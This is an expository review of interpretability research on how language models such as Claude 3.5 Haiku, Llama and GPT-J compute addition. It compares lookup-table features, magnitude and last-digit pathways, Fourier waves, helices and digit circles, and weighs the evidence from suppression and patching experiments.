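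The swap is a more demanding test because it should produce a particular wrong answer. Since 9+9=18, the predicted year should end in 8, and the model changed its answer from 1995 to 1998. Some of this change might come from suppression, which on its own had raised the probability of 998 from 0.1% to 8.5%. But the rise to 66.6% under weaker suppression is hard to explain without the added feature. The swap therefore supports both the feature's label and the claim that the model uses the feature in citations.

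This is still only one swap on one citation. Both the original pair and its replacement add up to more than 10, so the result does not show what happens to the tens digit when a pair that carries is replaced by one that doesn't.

### A sum as an intermediate step

In the citation, as in 36+59, the model has to output the sum itself, but in many calculations the sum is only an intermediate step. Lindsey and colleagues studied the prompt "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the start of a line of Python code that checks whether two values are equal. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completed it with 27, which is a single token, so the model had to find 9 and multiply it by 3 in one pass through the network.

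The attribution graph contains an addition lookup-table feature for 4+5 and a multiplication lookup-table feature for 3×9. The addition feature directly raises the score of the output "9", which would be correct for "4 + 5" but is wrong here. It also feeds features that use 9 as an input to the multiplication. Features for multiplying by 3 and for multiples of 9 also contribute to 27.

Which effect matters more depends on the context. Another group of features, the "expression type" features, is active on expressions where a sum is about to be multiplied. These features help activate both lookup-table features. They also activate a feature that seems to stand for a 9 computed as an intermediate step rather than a final answer.

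What keeps the model from answering "9" is largely unknown. This "intermediate 9" feature may help by marking the 9 as unfinished, since it lowers the score of "9" more than that of any other output. But Lindsey and colleagues are cautious about this explanation, because the feature's negative influence in the graph is weak and the strongest inputs lowering that score come from error nodes, which have no interpretation. The evidence for the rest of the account is also weaker than for the citation, because it comes from the attribution graph without an intervention like the swap.

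### Reuse in other models

Researchers outside Anthropic have tested whether Meta's Llama models, whose weights anyone can download, reuse their addition mechanisms elsewhere. They studied individual neurons or directions in the residual stream rather than using a cross-layer transcoder.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters, answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" They found that the model first adds 6 and 8 (August is the eighth month) as ordinary numbers to get 14, and then converts 14 into February. As in the journal citation, one of the two numbers, here the 8, does not appear in the text.

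To test this, the researchers located the part of the residual stream that holds the sum and copied it from one prompt to another. Copying it from "6+8=" into a question about months, for example, should make the model answer February. Such transfers into month questions gave the predicted answer about as often as the model normally answers these questions correctly. When the researchers copied from month questions into plain sums, the model gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were too large by exactly 100, such as 114 instead of 14.

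When the model answered a question about months wrongly, copying its internal sum into a plain addition prompt still produced the correct number in 63% of cases. On "twenty months after October", for example, the model correctly computed 30 but failed to turn it into a month. Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons in one layer, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons. The model uses these same neurons for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums.

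These results support the idea that one mechanism for addition serves many contexts, but not the idea that this mechanism is a lookup table. Feucht and colleagues describe the 28 neurons in terms of waves with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. The neurons are also gated, meaning that each multiplies two weighted sums together, so the parallelogram constraint does not apply.

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (July 2026), Naganna, Sijan and Kalita posed each calculation as a symbolic expression, as Python code and as a word problem. They tested three Llama models with about 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. For most operations and formats, they selected 200 problems that the model solved correctly, and used half to find the important neurons and half to test the result.

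To rank the neurons, the researchers first used a quick estimate to pick 2,000 candidates in each layer. They then replaced each candidate's activity with its activity on a problem with different numbers, and measured how much this changed the probabilities of the two answers. They did this separately for each format and kept the neurons that ranked highly in all three. The overlap between formats was greatest for the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer and declined as they included lower-ranked ones.

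Two interventions tested whether the shared neurons matter. In the first, the researchers kept these neurons and set all other MLP neurons in the later layers to their average activity. Performance on addition and subtraction was close to normal when they kept enough neurons, roughly 100 to 500 per layer. In the second, they set only the shared neurons to their average activity. Performance fell quickly, while averaging an equal number of random neurons had little effect.

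The researchers also looked at problems that a model solved in one format but not another. They copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80–85% of those in multiplication. Copying random neurons corrected almost none. Naganna and colleagues conclude that most failures occur because the same neurons have the wrong activity, not because the model uses different neurons for different formats.

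The experiment more firmly supports a narrower conclusion, that later parts of the model use the neurons in the same way in every format. The successful run had the same operands, so its late neurons already contained information about the correct answer, and copying them may have just transferred that answer. In that case, the experiment would not show that the failed run had been attempting the same calculation.

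Naganna and colleagues then classified the neurons by the arithmetic pattern each responds to, using a scheme from Nikankin and colleagues. For addition in the 8-billion-parameter model, 53.9% of the shared neurons got exactly the same labels in all three formats, compared with about 5% when the researchers shuffled the labels. In the two smaller models, the figures were 44.3% and 36.0%. A neuron can have several labels, and many neurons without an exact match still had some labels in common across formats.

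Most of the labels concern the result. For symbolic addition in the largest model, 808 labels describe a pattern in the result's digits, 596 describe its remainder after division by some number, and 387 describe its range. Only 22 describe remainders of both operands, the kind closest to "_6 + _9", and 63 describe ranges of both operands, closest to "~36 + ~60". One likely reason is that the researchers examined only neurons in the later layers, from about the point where the answer becomes readable. In the trace for Claude, the features at that stage would mainly be sum features.

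The study is therefore good evidence that the last stages of addition are the same for symbols, words and code, but it provides little evidence about lookup-table features. Its three formats also state both numbers and the operation fairly openly. The citation of *Polymer* doesn't openly give both numbers or state the operation. The closest support from another model for cases like this is the work on months and weekdays.

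## How an estimate and a last digit give the answer without carrying

The tens digits of 36 and 59 add up to 8, but the tens digit of the answer is 9. In longhand addition, the carry adds the missing 1. The published diagram for this sum has no box for a carry, so another part of it has to select 95 over 85. The estimate of the sum can do this, because it doesn't have to be exact to distinguish two numbers 10 apart.

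### How accurate the estimate has to be

Numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart. Suppose a method takes the number with the correct last digit that is nearest to the estimate. It gives the true sum whenever

*|estimate − true sum| < 5*

Every other number with the correct last digit is at least 10 away from the true sum, so an estimate less than 5 away from the true sum is closer to it than to any other candidate. If the error is exactly 5, two candidates are equally close. If it is larger, the method gives a wrong answer, usually one that is off by 10.

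If the estimate for 36+59 is 92 and the last digit is 5, the nearest candidate is 95, which is 3 away, and the next nearest is 85, which is 7 away. The method therefore gives 95 without carrying. Choosing between 85 and 95 replaces the carry, because when a number in the thirties is added to one in the fifties, a sum ending in 5 is either 85, with no carry, or 95, with one.

This calculation illustrates the logic, as do the ones below that use invented rules or treat labels as numbers. They are not findings about Claude, which is not known to have a step that measures distances between numbers.

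### Why rounding to tens is not enough

Popular accounts of Claude's method can make it sound like rounding both numbers to the nearest ten, a simple way to estimate a sum. *Anthropic has developed an AI 'brain scanner' to understand how LLMs work*, a news article, quotes a retelling from MIT Technology Review in which Claude adds "40ish and 60ish" and "57ish and 36ish", and later arrives at "92ish".

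The first of these pairs can't be the whole mechanism, because rounding 36 and 59 gives 40 + 60 = 100, which is equally far from 95 and 105. The label on the coarse lookup-table box in the published diagram, "~40 + ~50", has the same problem if read literally, because it gives 90, which is equally far from 85 and 95.

No way of combining the rounded operands with the last digit of the sum can always give the right answer. In both 36+59=95 and 43+62=105, the operands round to 40 and 60 and the sum ends in 5. A method that uses only this information must give the same answer to both, so it gets at least one wrong.

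Such failures are common. If 5 rounds up, rounding changes each operand by between −4 and +5, depending on its last digit. Of the 100 ordered pairs of last digits, 69 give a total error of less than 5 in either direction, 10 give exactly 5 and 21 give more than 5. For example, 36+57 would come out as 103 instead of 93, because the rounded operands again add up to 100. Claude 3.5 Haiku got all 10,000 sums right, so it can't be relying on operands rounded to tens.

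The estimate therefore has to keep a little information about the operands' last digits. Rounding each operand to the nearest multiple of 5 would be enough. Each would then be off by at most 2 and the total by at most 4, so the condition would always hold. In this example, 36 becomes 35 and 59 becomes 60, which add up to 95.

The moderate-precision path matters because it distinguishes 95 from 105. Read literally, "57ish and 36ish" gives 93, which is only 2 away from the correct answer. A retelling that kept only "40ish plus 60ish" would leave out this part of the method.

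Even fairly broad features can preserve the necessary information if several of them overlap. In an invented example, one feature is most active when an operand is 57 and another when it is 62. Each feature's activity peaks at 10 and falls by 1 for every unit of distance from its preferred number. An operand of 59 gives activities of 8 and 7, while an operand of 60 gives 7 and 8, so the two features together distinguish neighboring numbers. It is less clear how finely Claude's features do this. Ameisen and colleagues describe the paths' combined estimate only as moderately precise.

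### Adding up the votes

The rule of choosing the nearest candidate describes the result, but the model reaches its answer by adding up scores. An invented scoring rule shows how votes from size features and last-digit features can select 95:

*score(n) = 10 − |n − 92| + bonus*

The bonus is 5 if *n* ends in 5 and 0 otherwise.

| Number | Score for size | Bonus for last digit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
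| 85 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| 92 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 95 | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| 105 | −3 | 5 | 2 |

The size score is highest for 92, and the bonus is the same for 85, 95 and 105. Their total is highest for 95. This works only if the bonus is greater than 3, the amount the size score drops between 92 and 95. With a bonus of 2, the answer would be 92.

If the model converted these scores into probabilities in the usual way, 95 would get about 77%, 92 about 10% and 85 about 1%. Without the bonus for the right last digit, 92 would get 46%, its two neighbors 17% each and 95 about 2%, so the probability would be spread over numbers of about the right size.

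Votes don't remove the problem with rounding to tens. If the size score peaked at 100, then 95, 100 and 105 would all get a total of 10. Adding a second size score of the same shape that peaked at 93 would break the tie, giving totals of 18 for 95, 13 for 100 and 8 for 105. A coarse estimate can therefore be combined with a finer one without making the answer wrong, as long as the finer one has enough weight.

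Claude's computation is less uniform than this example, because "sum = _95" already combines the two pathways before the output. Ameisen and colleagues say the pathways interfere constructively, like waves that reinforce each other where their peaks coincide. In their view, the model uses several intermediate heuristics instead of one procedure that gives a single confident result.

### Suppression experiments on 36+59

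Ameisen and colleagues tested this account by suppressing each box in the diagram in turn, setting its features to the negative of their original activity. They kept the attention patterns from the undisturbed run.

Each feature can write to many layers, and a change in an early layer already influences the later ones, so an experiment that added the change at every layer could count the same effect twice. The researchers therefore calculated the altered MLP outputs once for a chosen range of layers and held them at those values. After that range, the model ran normally.

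They found the following effects:

| Suppressed box | Effect |
|---|---|
| "_6" | Weakens the last-digit pathway and leaves the magnitude pathway mostly intact; the answer is 98 |
| "_9" | Weakens the last-digit pathway and leaves the magnitude pathway mostly intact; the answer is 91 |
| "~30" or "~59" | Weakens the magnitude pathway and leaves the last-digit pathway alone |
| "_6 + _9" | Spreads the output over a range of 5 |
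| "sum = _95" | Spreads the output over a wider band |

The main result is that the pathways are separate. Suppressing the last-digit feature of either operand changed the last digit of Claude's answer, but the tens digit remained 9. In the longhand method, the tens digit depends on the ones column, so interfering with the ones should often change the tens as well.

Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into numerology about these answers, and an explanation that fits the 98 doesn't fit the 91. The model answered 98 confidently when "_6" was suppressed. This could be because the only last digit left was the 9 of 59, and 9+9=18 ends in 8. The connections between features make this plausible, since "add _9" also feeds the lookup-table feature "_9 + _9". By the same reasoning, suppressing "_9" should leave the 6, and 6+6=12 would give 92, but the model answered 91.

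One match in two attempts is weak evidence. If each suppression had made the model output one of the nine other digits at random, at least one match would occur about 21% of the time. The tens digit is stronger evidence, because it stayed the same in both experiments.

The two wrong answers, 98 and 91, also fit the idea that "sum ~92" is a label for several overlapping features rather than a single value. If the model had chosen the number ending in 8 nearest to exactly 92, it would have answered 88. Answering 98 requires an estimate above 93, and answering 91 rather than 101 requires an estimate below 96. An estimate close to the true sum, 95, satisfies both conditions. This inference assumes that the suppression changed only the last digit, but the researchers describe the magnitude pathway as mostly, not completely, intact.

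Suppressing "_6 + _9" produced a less definite answer than suppressing "_6". One possible reason is that suppressing "_6" lets another lookup-table feature take over, while suppressing "_6 + _9" activates no clear substitute. Without a substitute, the output depends mainly on the size features, as in the voting example without the bonus. If a spread of 5 reflects the precision of those features, they locate the sum about as accurately as the condition requires.

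According to Ameisen and colleagues, the wider spread after suppressing "sum = _95" may come from the "sum ~92" features. It also makes sense that this suppression removes more information, because "sum = _95" combines the last digit with the size.

### How far to trust the suppression results

Some of these effects follow almost automatically from the procedure. One chain in the graph runs from "_6" to "_6 + _9" to "sum = _5" to the answer. With attention fixed, the weight behind the first arrow also determines the direct effect in the experiment, so suppressing "_6" is almost certain to weaken "_6 + _9".

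Suppressing "_6" mainly tests the later links. The replacement model could contain a connection from "_6 + _9" to "sum = _5" that the original model lacks. Suppressing "_6" might then weaken the lookup-table feature without affecting "sum = _5" or the answer. The result is therefore informative mainly because the weakening extends beyond the first link to the rest of the last-digit pathway.

A similar qualification applies to the magnitude pathway. If the graph has no direct connection from "_6" to a size feature, the procedure guarantees that "_6" has no direct effect on that feature. The experiment can then test only for indirect effects, and it found little influence by those routes. It also held attention fixed, so it could not detect whether some attention heads would have moved different information to the "=" token without "_6". The experiment therefore shows the separation only for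 the attention patterns of the original run.

Ameisen and colleagues also had to choose how strongly to suppress features, and they call their choices somewhat ad hoc and based on what worked. Setting features to zero often changed the output too little, so they had to use negative values. They suspect that their experiments capture the model's mechanisms only partly, even where the features play the expected role. Feucht and colleagues similarly needed a scaling factor of 10 to steer Llama-3.1-8B's sums toward a chosen value. They took this as a sign that later computation might partly counteract the change.

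Negative values also make particular wrong answers harder to interpret. A transcoder feature's activity is normally zero or more, so a negative value puts the model into a state it would not reach by itself through this feature, which is more than just indicating that the number doesn't end in 6. The answer 91 may result from that unusual state and have no arithmetical explanation.

The same factor of −1 also doesn't affect every box equally. In the researchers' acronym example, suppressing a box with only one feature at −1 had little effect on the answer, but suppressing it at −5 had a noticeable one. Another box in that diagram contained six features. A box with an important role can therefore have a small effect because it contains few features or acts indirectly.

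The researchers also chose the layers, typically by trying several ranges and using the one with the largest effect. This makes the measured effects look stronger than they would for an arbitrary range. It matters less for the tens digit, because choosing the range that lowers the score of 95 the most doesn't specifically favor 98 or 91 as the replacement.

### Whether Claude has a separate carry signal

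Neither of the two Anthropic papers describes a search for a carry feature. Lindsey and colleagues' account of addition mentions carrying only in the model's explanation of its answer.

A carry feature would be easy to recognize on an operand plot because it would show a small triangle in each 10-by-10 block of the grid. The last digits add up to 10 or more for 45 of the 100 ordered pairs, so the feature would be active on 4,500 of the 10,000 sums. A network could also compute it easily by adding the two last digits and activating the feature if the total exceeded 9.5. Unlike a feature for sums ending in 5, it would not need an intermediate step.

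None of the main types that Ameisen and colleagues describe has this pattern. This is some evidence against a separate carry feature, but it is not a direct test. A carry signal could be part of the activity that the transcoder failed to reproduce, or among the features the researchers left out of the simplified diagram.

The model might also use information about the carry without having a separate feature for it. Whenever "_6 + _9" is active, the ones column produces a carry, so the feature could favor a higher tens digit as well as a final 5. The suppression experiments don't rule this out. If suppressing "_6" made the model replace 6+9 with 9+9, the new pair would also carry, and the tens digit would stay at 9.

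A more decisive experiment would replace the lookup-table feature "_6 + _9" with "_2 + _3" in 36+59. Both pairs give a final 5, but only 6 + 9 produces a carry. If the tens digit depends only on the size features, the answer should remain 95. If the lookup-table feature also helps set the tens digit, 85 should become more likely. Neither paper reports this swap.

*Modular Arithmetic* (2025), a study of how language models compute the separate digits of a result, includes a similar test for other models. The researchers changed the activity of neurons responsible for the units digit, using a second sum in which the units produce a carry. In their example, the output should be 572 if these neurons determine only the units digit, and 582 if they also pass on the carry.

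Another approach is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a particular piece of information from a model's internal activity. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) used probes to look for carries in three-digit addition, and *The Shape of Addition* (2026) also considered a continuous version of the carry. A successful probe shows that the activity contains information about the carry, but not that the model uses it to produce the answer.

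In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), researchers changed the part of a model's activity that they had identified with carrying. The results did not support a simple causal account of the carry, but the researchers caution that the network may still contain carry information.

How a model represents the tens digit provides less direct evidence. If a model worked out the tens digit exactly, some of its neurons might track that digit as cleanly as others track the last digit. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* compared how neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct track the two digits, using all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. It measured how well each neuron's contribution to the answer separated sums with a given digit from all other sums. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, while 1 and 0 both mean perfect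 separation, with 0 meaning that the contribution is lower when the digit is present.

For every possible last digit, the researchers found at least one neuron with a score of 0.9 or more, or 0.1 or less. The best neuron for sums ending in 1 scored 0.999, and its plot showed clean diagonals. Many neurons also had high scores for particular tens digits, but their plots were generally noisier. The best score for a tens digit of 1, for example, was 0.891. The researchers suggest that these neurons may approximate the size of the whole sum instead of computing its tens digit directly.

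## Other accounts of how language models add

Several groups studied addition in language models before Anthropic published its trace, and others have since. Most used openly available models and did not use a transcoder. They disagree about whether the basic units of the computation are single neurons, waves, positions on a helix or separate digits.

### Many simple rules in single neurons

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) asked in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* whether language models calculate with a general algorithm or recall memorized answers, and concluded that the models do neither. The researchers tested Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and reported their main results for Llama3-8B.

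To find the parts of the model that matter, they first swapped in activity from a different problem for one MLP layer or attention head at a time, much as Naganna and colleagues later did for neurons. Only a few attention heads had much effect, and each copied information from one position to the last position. Most of the remaining computation took place in the MLP layers at the last position. The researchers then kept the important components and set all others to their average activity. The reduced model retained 96% of the full model's performance, measured by the score of the correct answer.

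In the middle and late MLP layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough. Many were active on a recognizable pattern of problems. One, for example, was active on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of numbers in that range. Nikankin and colleagues call such a rule a heuristic. Some heuristics respond to both operands and promote matching answers directly. Others respond to one operand and mainly supply information to later layers.

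To classify a neuron, the researchers compared the problems that activated it most with the problems that fit a given rule, and assigned the rule if the overlap was above 60%. By this standard, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation followed at least one rule. The threshold is fairly loose, and the researchers wrote the rules after looking at the neurons, so the figure doesn't mean the rules fully describe these neurons.

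Two experiments tested whether the rules matter. In the first, the researchers switched off all neurons of one type. Accuracy started at 95% and fell by an average of 29% on problems that fit the rule, and by less on other problems. The model still solved many of the matching problems, partly because several rules apply to each one. In the second experiment, for each problem, they switched off neurons whose rules fit its operands and answer. This reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons with unrelated rules. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 matching neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero at every stage of training tested.

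Ameisen and colleagues consider their results on Claude a replication of this view. Rules about one operand correspond to add features and rules about the result to sum features, and both studies found precise and imprecise versions of each. The main difference is that Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered collection of rules, each of which slightly raises the score of the right answer, while in Claude the add, lookup-table and sum features form a sequence. This difference is partly due to method, because Nikankin and colleagues tested which neurons matter but did not map the connections between them. Even so, their rules about single operands imply at least two steps.

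The neuron study also examined why Llama3-8B sometimes gets a sum wrong. On average, more neurons had rules that matched the problems it got wrong than the problems it got right, so the model did not lack suitable rules. But together, the matching neurons raised the correct answer's score slightly less on the problems it got wrong. This fits the idea that the answer depends on the combined effect of many neurons.

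### Slow waves for size and fast waves for remainders

A second line of work describes numbers with waves, quantities that rise and fall regularly as the number increases. A wave's period is the distance between neighboring peaks. A wave with period 2 separates even numbers from odd ones, and a wave with period 10 has the same value for all numbers with the same last digit. The Fourier transform is a standard way to break any pattern over a range of numbers into such waves.

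In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) applied this tool to GPT-2-XL, a model with 48 layers and about 1.5 billion parameters. They first trained it further on sums of numbers up to 260, in problems such as "Put together 15 and 93." It then answered 99.74% of new problems correctly.

The researchers converted the output of each layer into scores for all possible answers. Some layers favored numbers close to the correct sum, while others favored every number that leaves a particular remainder when divided. For 15+93=108, MLP layer 33 favored even numbers. Across the last 15 layers, the strongest fast waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. The model's provisional answer improved gradually, and between layers 20 and 30 it was usually wrong but often within 10 of the correct sum.

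To test whether the waves matter, Zhou and colleagues filtered them out of the layers' outputs. They counted waves with a period of up to about 10 as fast and all others as slow. The model's accuracy changed as follows:

| Layers filtered | Without slow waves | Without fast waves |
|---|---|---|
| MLP | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

Without slow waves in the MLP layers, the model's answers were off by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100 but still had the correct last digit. Without fast waves in the attention layers, its answers were off by less than 6. One would expect Claude to make the first kind of mistake if its approximate-magnitude pathway failed. The second kind resembles the effect of suppressing "_6 + _9", which spread Claude's answer over a range of 5.

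Another result in the table may conflict with the trace of Claude. The last digit depends mostly on the attention layers in GPT-2-XL, whereas in Claude, features that stand in for MLP layers determine it and attention only delivers information about the operands. But the filtering experiment shows only that information about the last digit passes through GPT-2-XL's attention layers, which may not compute it.

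GPT-2-XL seems to have acquired the fast waves from ordinary text. When the researchers trained the same design from scratch on addition alone, it showed no strong fast waves, reached 94.44% accuracy and was often off by one. The much smaller GPT-2-small, also trained from scratch, reached only 53.95%. An embedding is the list of numbers that initially represents a token. When the researchers gave GPT-2-small the number embeddings of a model already trained on text and kept them fixed, it reached 100% in all five runs. A model that has only learned to predict text can therefore represent numbers in a form well suited to addition.

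Zhou and colleagues found similar waves in GPT-J and Phi-2, which they gave four worked examples in the prompt instead of further training. Of the mistakes these models made, 93% of GPT-J's and 73% of Phi-2's were off by a multiple of 10. So were all the mistakes made by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose internals the researchers could not examine. Such mistakes fit a method that finds the last digit separately from the size, but a pupil who forgets a carry is also off by 10, so the errors alone don't show which method a model used.

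### Numbers on a helix

Two waves with the same period, one shifted by a quarter of a period, can be the coordinates of a point on a circle. As the number increases, the point moves around the circle. If a third coordinate grows steadily with the number, the path becomes a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed that models represent numbers on a generalized helix, with four circles and one shared line:

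*helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]*

The brackets contain nine quantities, one for the line and two for each circle. The matrix *C*, which the researchers fitted to each model, determines where these quantities appear in the residual stream. They tested three models on all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B got 98.0%. Their detailed analysis covers GPT-J, whose neurons have a simpler form than Llama's.

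To test the helix causally, they gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first operand. They then replaced the model's activity at that operand's position with the helix's prediction for the right operand, and measured how much the score of the right answer rose. In the best layer it rose by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the real activity. A general-purpose summary of the activity, also with nine quantities, gave 6.13, and a polynomial gave 3.09. The helix therefore captures most of the information that GPT-J takes from an operand when adding. The helix did worse than the general-purpose summary on division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and simple equations, so it probably isn't everything the model represents about a number.

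Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced how GPT-J uses the helices. A small group of attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copies the helices of both numbers to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 convert it into scores for the possible answers. The researchers call this the Clock algorithm, a name from earlier work on very small networks.

Five of the 20 most important heads, nearly all in layers 24 to 26, pass the finished sum from the MLP layers to the output. If GPT-2-XL has similar heads, they could explain why filtering its attention layers damaged the last digit even though other layers had computed it.

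### 36+59 by rotation

On each circle, a number corresponds to a certain number of turns, of which only the fraction matters. With period 10, the number 36 makes 3.6 turns and ends at 0.6 of a turn. Adding two numbers means adding their turns:

| Period | 36 | 59 | Total turns | What the position indicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | The sum is odd |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | The sum is a multiple of 5 |
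| 10 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 | The sum ends in 5 |
| 100 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.95 | The sum is 95 or 195 |

On the circle with period 10, the total of 1.5 turns ends at the same point as 0.5 turns, which represents 5. The extra full turn corresponds to the carry. The circle with period 2 indicates that the sum is odd, and the circle with period 5 indicates that it is a multiple of 5, so together they also give a last digit of 5.

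The circle with period 100 can identify 95 without the other circles, since 95 is at 0.95 of a turn, but only if the position is read very precisely. Suppose, for illustration, that every reading is off by 0.03 of a turn. With period 100, 95 would be read as 92 or 98. With period 10, the same error changes the reading by only 0.3, which isn't enough to change the last digit.

To find 95 from the slow circle alone, the model must keep its error below 0.005 of a turn, or 1.8 degrees. If it uses both circles, the error on each can be ten times as large, anything below 0.05 of a turn, or 18 degrees. The fast circle then still gives the correct last digit, and the slow one gives an estimate less than 5 away from the true sum, which is enough to pick out 95 from the other numbers ending in 5. The model needs the line to tell 95 from 195, because both numbers are at the same point on all four circles.

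Adding the turns is harder for a network than it looks, because the model stores each position as a pair of coordinates, not as an angle. The coordinates of the total depend on products of the original ones:

*cos(α+β) = cos α × cos β − sin α × sin β*

With period 10, 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324 degrees. The formula gives −0.65 − 0.35 = −1, which is the cosine of 180 degrees. A simple neuron can't compute the products in this formula directly, because it only adds its inputs before applying its nonlinear function. This limit is closely related to the parallelogram constraint.

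Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLP layers use this kind of formula, but they could not isolate the calculation in the model. Their evidence shows that helices for the two operands go into these layers and a helix for the sum comes out, but not that the layers compute the sum's helix by rotation. They also say the Clock algorithm may be only one of several methods that a model uses together. The helix for the sum had less causal effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models, which they attribute to Llama's more complex neurons.

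### Comparing rotation with the two pathways

The circle with period 10 corresponds closely to Claude's last-digit pathway, since both determine the 5 from the operands' last digits alone, without a carry. The circle with period 100, read imprecisely, corresponds to the approximate-magnitude pathway. Ameisen and colleagues describe the transcoder's features as essentially high-precision and low-precision versions of the Clock method.

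The same unit can also fit both descriptions. Suppose a neuron's input is a wave of period 10 that reaches 1 when the sum ends in 5. At sums ending in 4 or 6, the wave is 0.81. If the neuron is active only when its input is above 0.9, it is active exactly on the sums that end in 5. Kantamneni and Tegmark would describe this neuron by its wave, and Nikankin and colleagues would describe it by its rule. Ameisen and colleagues would call a feature with the same plot "sum = _5". When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of GPT-J's most important neurons with a fit based on such waves, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs.

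The accounts differ more on how the operands combine. In Claude's trace, the 5 comes from "_6 + _9", a unit for one pair of digits, whereas rotation would treat 6 and 9 like any other pair. Nobody has isolated the rotation itself, so a network could conceivably carry it out with many units that each handle a few pairs. The pairs could also come partly from the transcoder, which might split one helix into many features. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their features may not be the simplest way to divide the computation, and that some of the less important periodic features could be artifacts.

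They also point to features that waves don't describe, such as those for numbers starting with 9 or 95. Numbers starting with 9 are 9 itself, 90 to 99 and 900 to 999, which are blocks of different lengths at unequal distances. Enough waves can reproduce any pattern, but the helix's four periods and line are not enough for this one. The numbers 95 and 195 have the same position on all four circles, so a feature active on 95 but not on 195 has to use the line to favor smaller numbers. The numbers 850 and 950 also share a position, so a feature active on 950 but not on 850 has to favor larger numbers. A feature for "starts with 9" would need to do both, which is impossible if it only adds up weighted coordinates of the helix and applies a threshold.

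This argument is weaker for small numbers. Between 0 and 99, a single wave of period 100 with a suitable threshold can pick out 90 to 99 and miss only the number 9. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted their helix to operands in this range and noticed that GPT-J represents three-digit numbers differently. The features therefore show that the helix is an incomplete general account of numbers, but they are weaker evidence against its role in 36+59. Ameisen and colleagues say only that these features are consistent with some error in the helix approximation. They also found a feature, similarly hard to express in waves, that promotes what they call simple numbers, which include small numbers, multiples of 100 and a few others such as 360.

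### A separate circle for each digit

The helix has a separate circle for the last digit but not for the tens digit, because the circle with period 100 represents both digits together. Levy and Geva (2024) proposed in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* that every digit has its own circle.

One study began with the mistakes that Llama 3 8B makes when it adds several numbers. For a sum such as 132+238+324+139=833, the model is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. In tests with four to eight operands, about 80% of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit, often not the last one. If the model worked with a single noisy value for the whole number, most of its errors would be small.

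Levy and Geva then trained a probe for each digit. Each probe used the model's activity on a number to predict the digit's position on a circle of ten equally spaced points. They used 1,800 numbers up to 2,000 for training and 200 for testing. The probes got every digit right for 91% of numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. For digits in other bases, accuracy was typically 20% or less, except in base 5. Mistral receives each digit as a separate token, but Llama receives numbers up to 999 as single tokens, so the digit representations are not just a product of how the text is split.

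To test whether the circles affect the answer, Levy and Geva gave Llama prompts such as "375+0=" and rotated one digit's circle by half a turn in layer 3. This should change the digit by 5, for example from 375 to 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit. In about half of all cases, its answer was off by less than the place value of the changed digit, which is 10 in this example. A similar intervention on a linear representation of the number succeeded in less than 1% of cases. The circles therefore affect the answer, but the low rate of exact matches suggests that the model also uses other information. Levy and Geva mention that the model may have secondary representations and that some information may move on before layer 3.

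If a model added 36 and 59 on separate digit circles, it would get 0.6+0.9=1.5 turns for the ones, which gives 5, and 0.3+0.5=0.8 turns for the tens, which gives 8. The result would be 85 instead of 95, because the carry is lost. On the circle with period 100, 36 is at 0.36 turns rather than 0.3, so the ones digits also contribute to the total. Levy and Geva studied how models represent numbers, not how they add them, so they did not need to explain the carry.

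Their results are also compatible with the helix. The number 36 is at 0.36 of a turn on the circle with period 100, and its tens digit is at 0.3 of a turn on a digit circle. If a probe turns the circle with period 100 back by 0.045 of a turn, every number is within 0.045 of a turn of the correct point for its tens digit. These points are 0.1 of a turn apart, so the probe can identify the digit. The intervention doesn't distinguish the two accounts either, because half a turn on the circle with period 100 also changes 375 to 325. Being able to read and change the tens digit therefore doesn't show that the model stores it separately from the ones digit.

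### New evidence from 2026

Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B reuses its addition mechanism for calculations involving months, which supports the wave accounts. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes that work and calls the mechanism an "addition module" in which numbers form circles. Two other studies from the same year looked at models that write their answers one digit at a time.

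*The Shape of Addition* tests Qwen3-4B on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. The model writes the answer from left to right, so for each digit it needs the sum of that column and the carry from the columns to its right. The paper defines a continuous version of this carry, called the carry potential. For the tens digit of 36+59, the column sum is 3+5=8. The ones column adds up to 15, which is 1.5 tens, so the carry potential is 1.5. Rounding it down gives a carry of 1, so the tens digit is 8+1=9.

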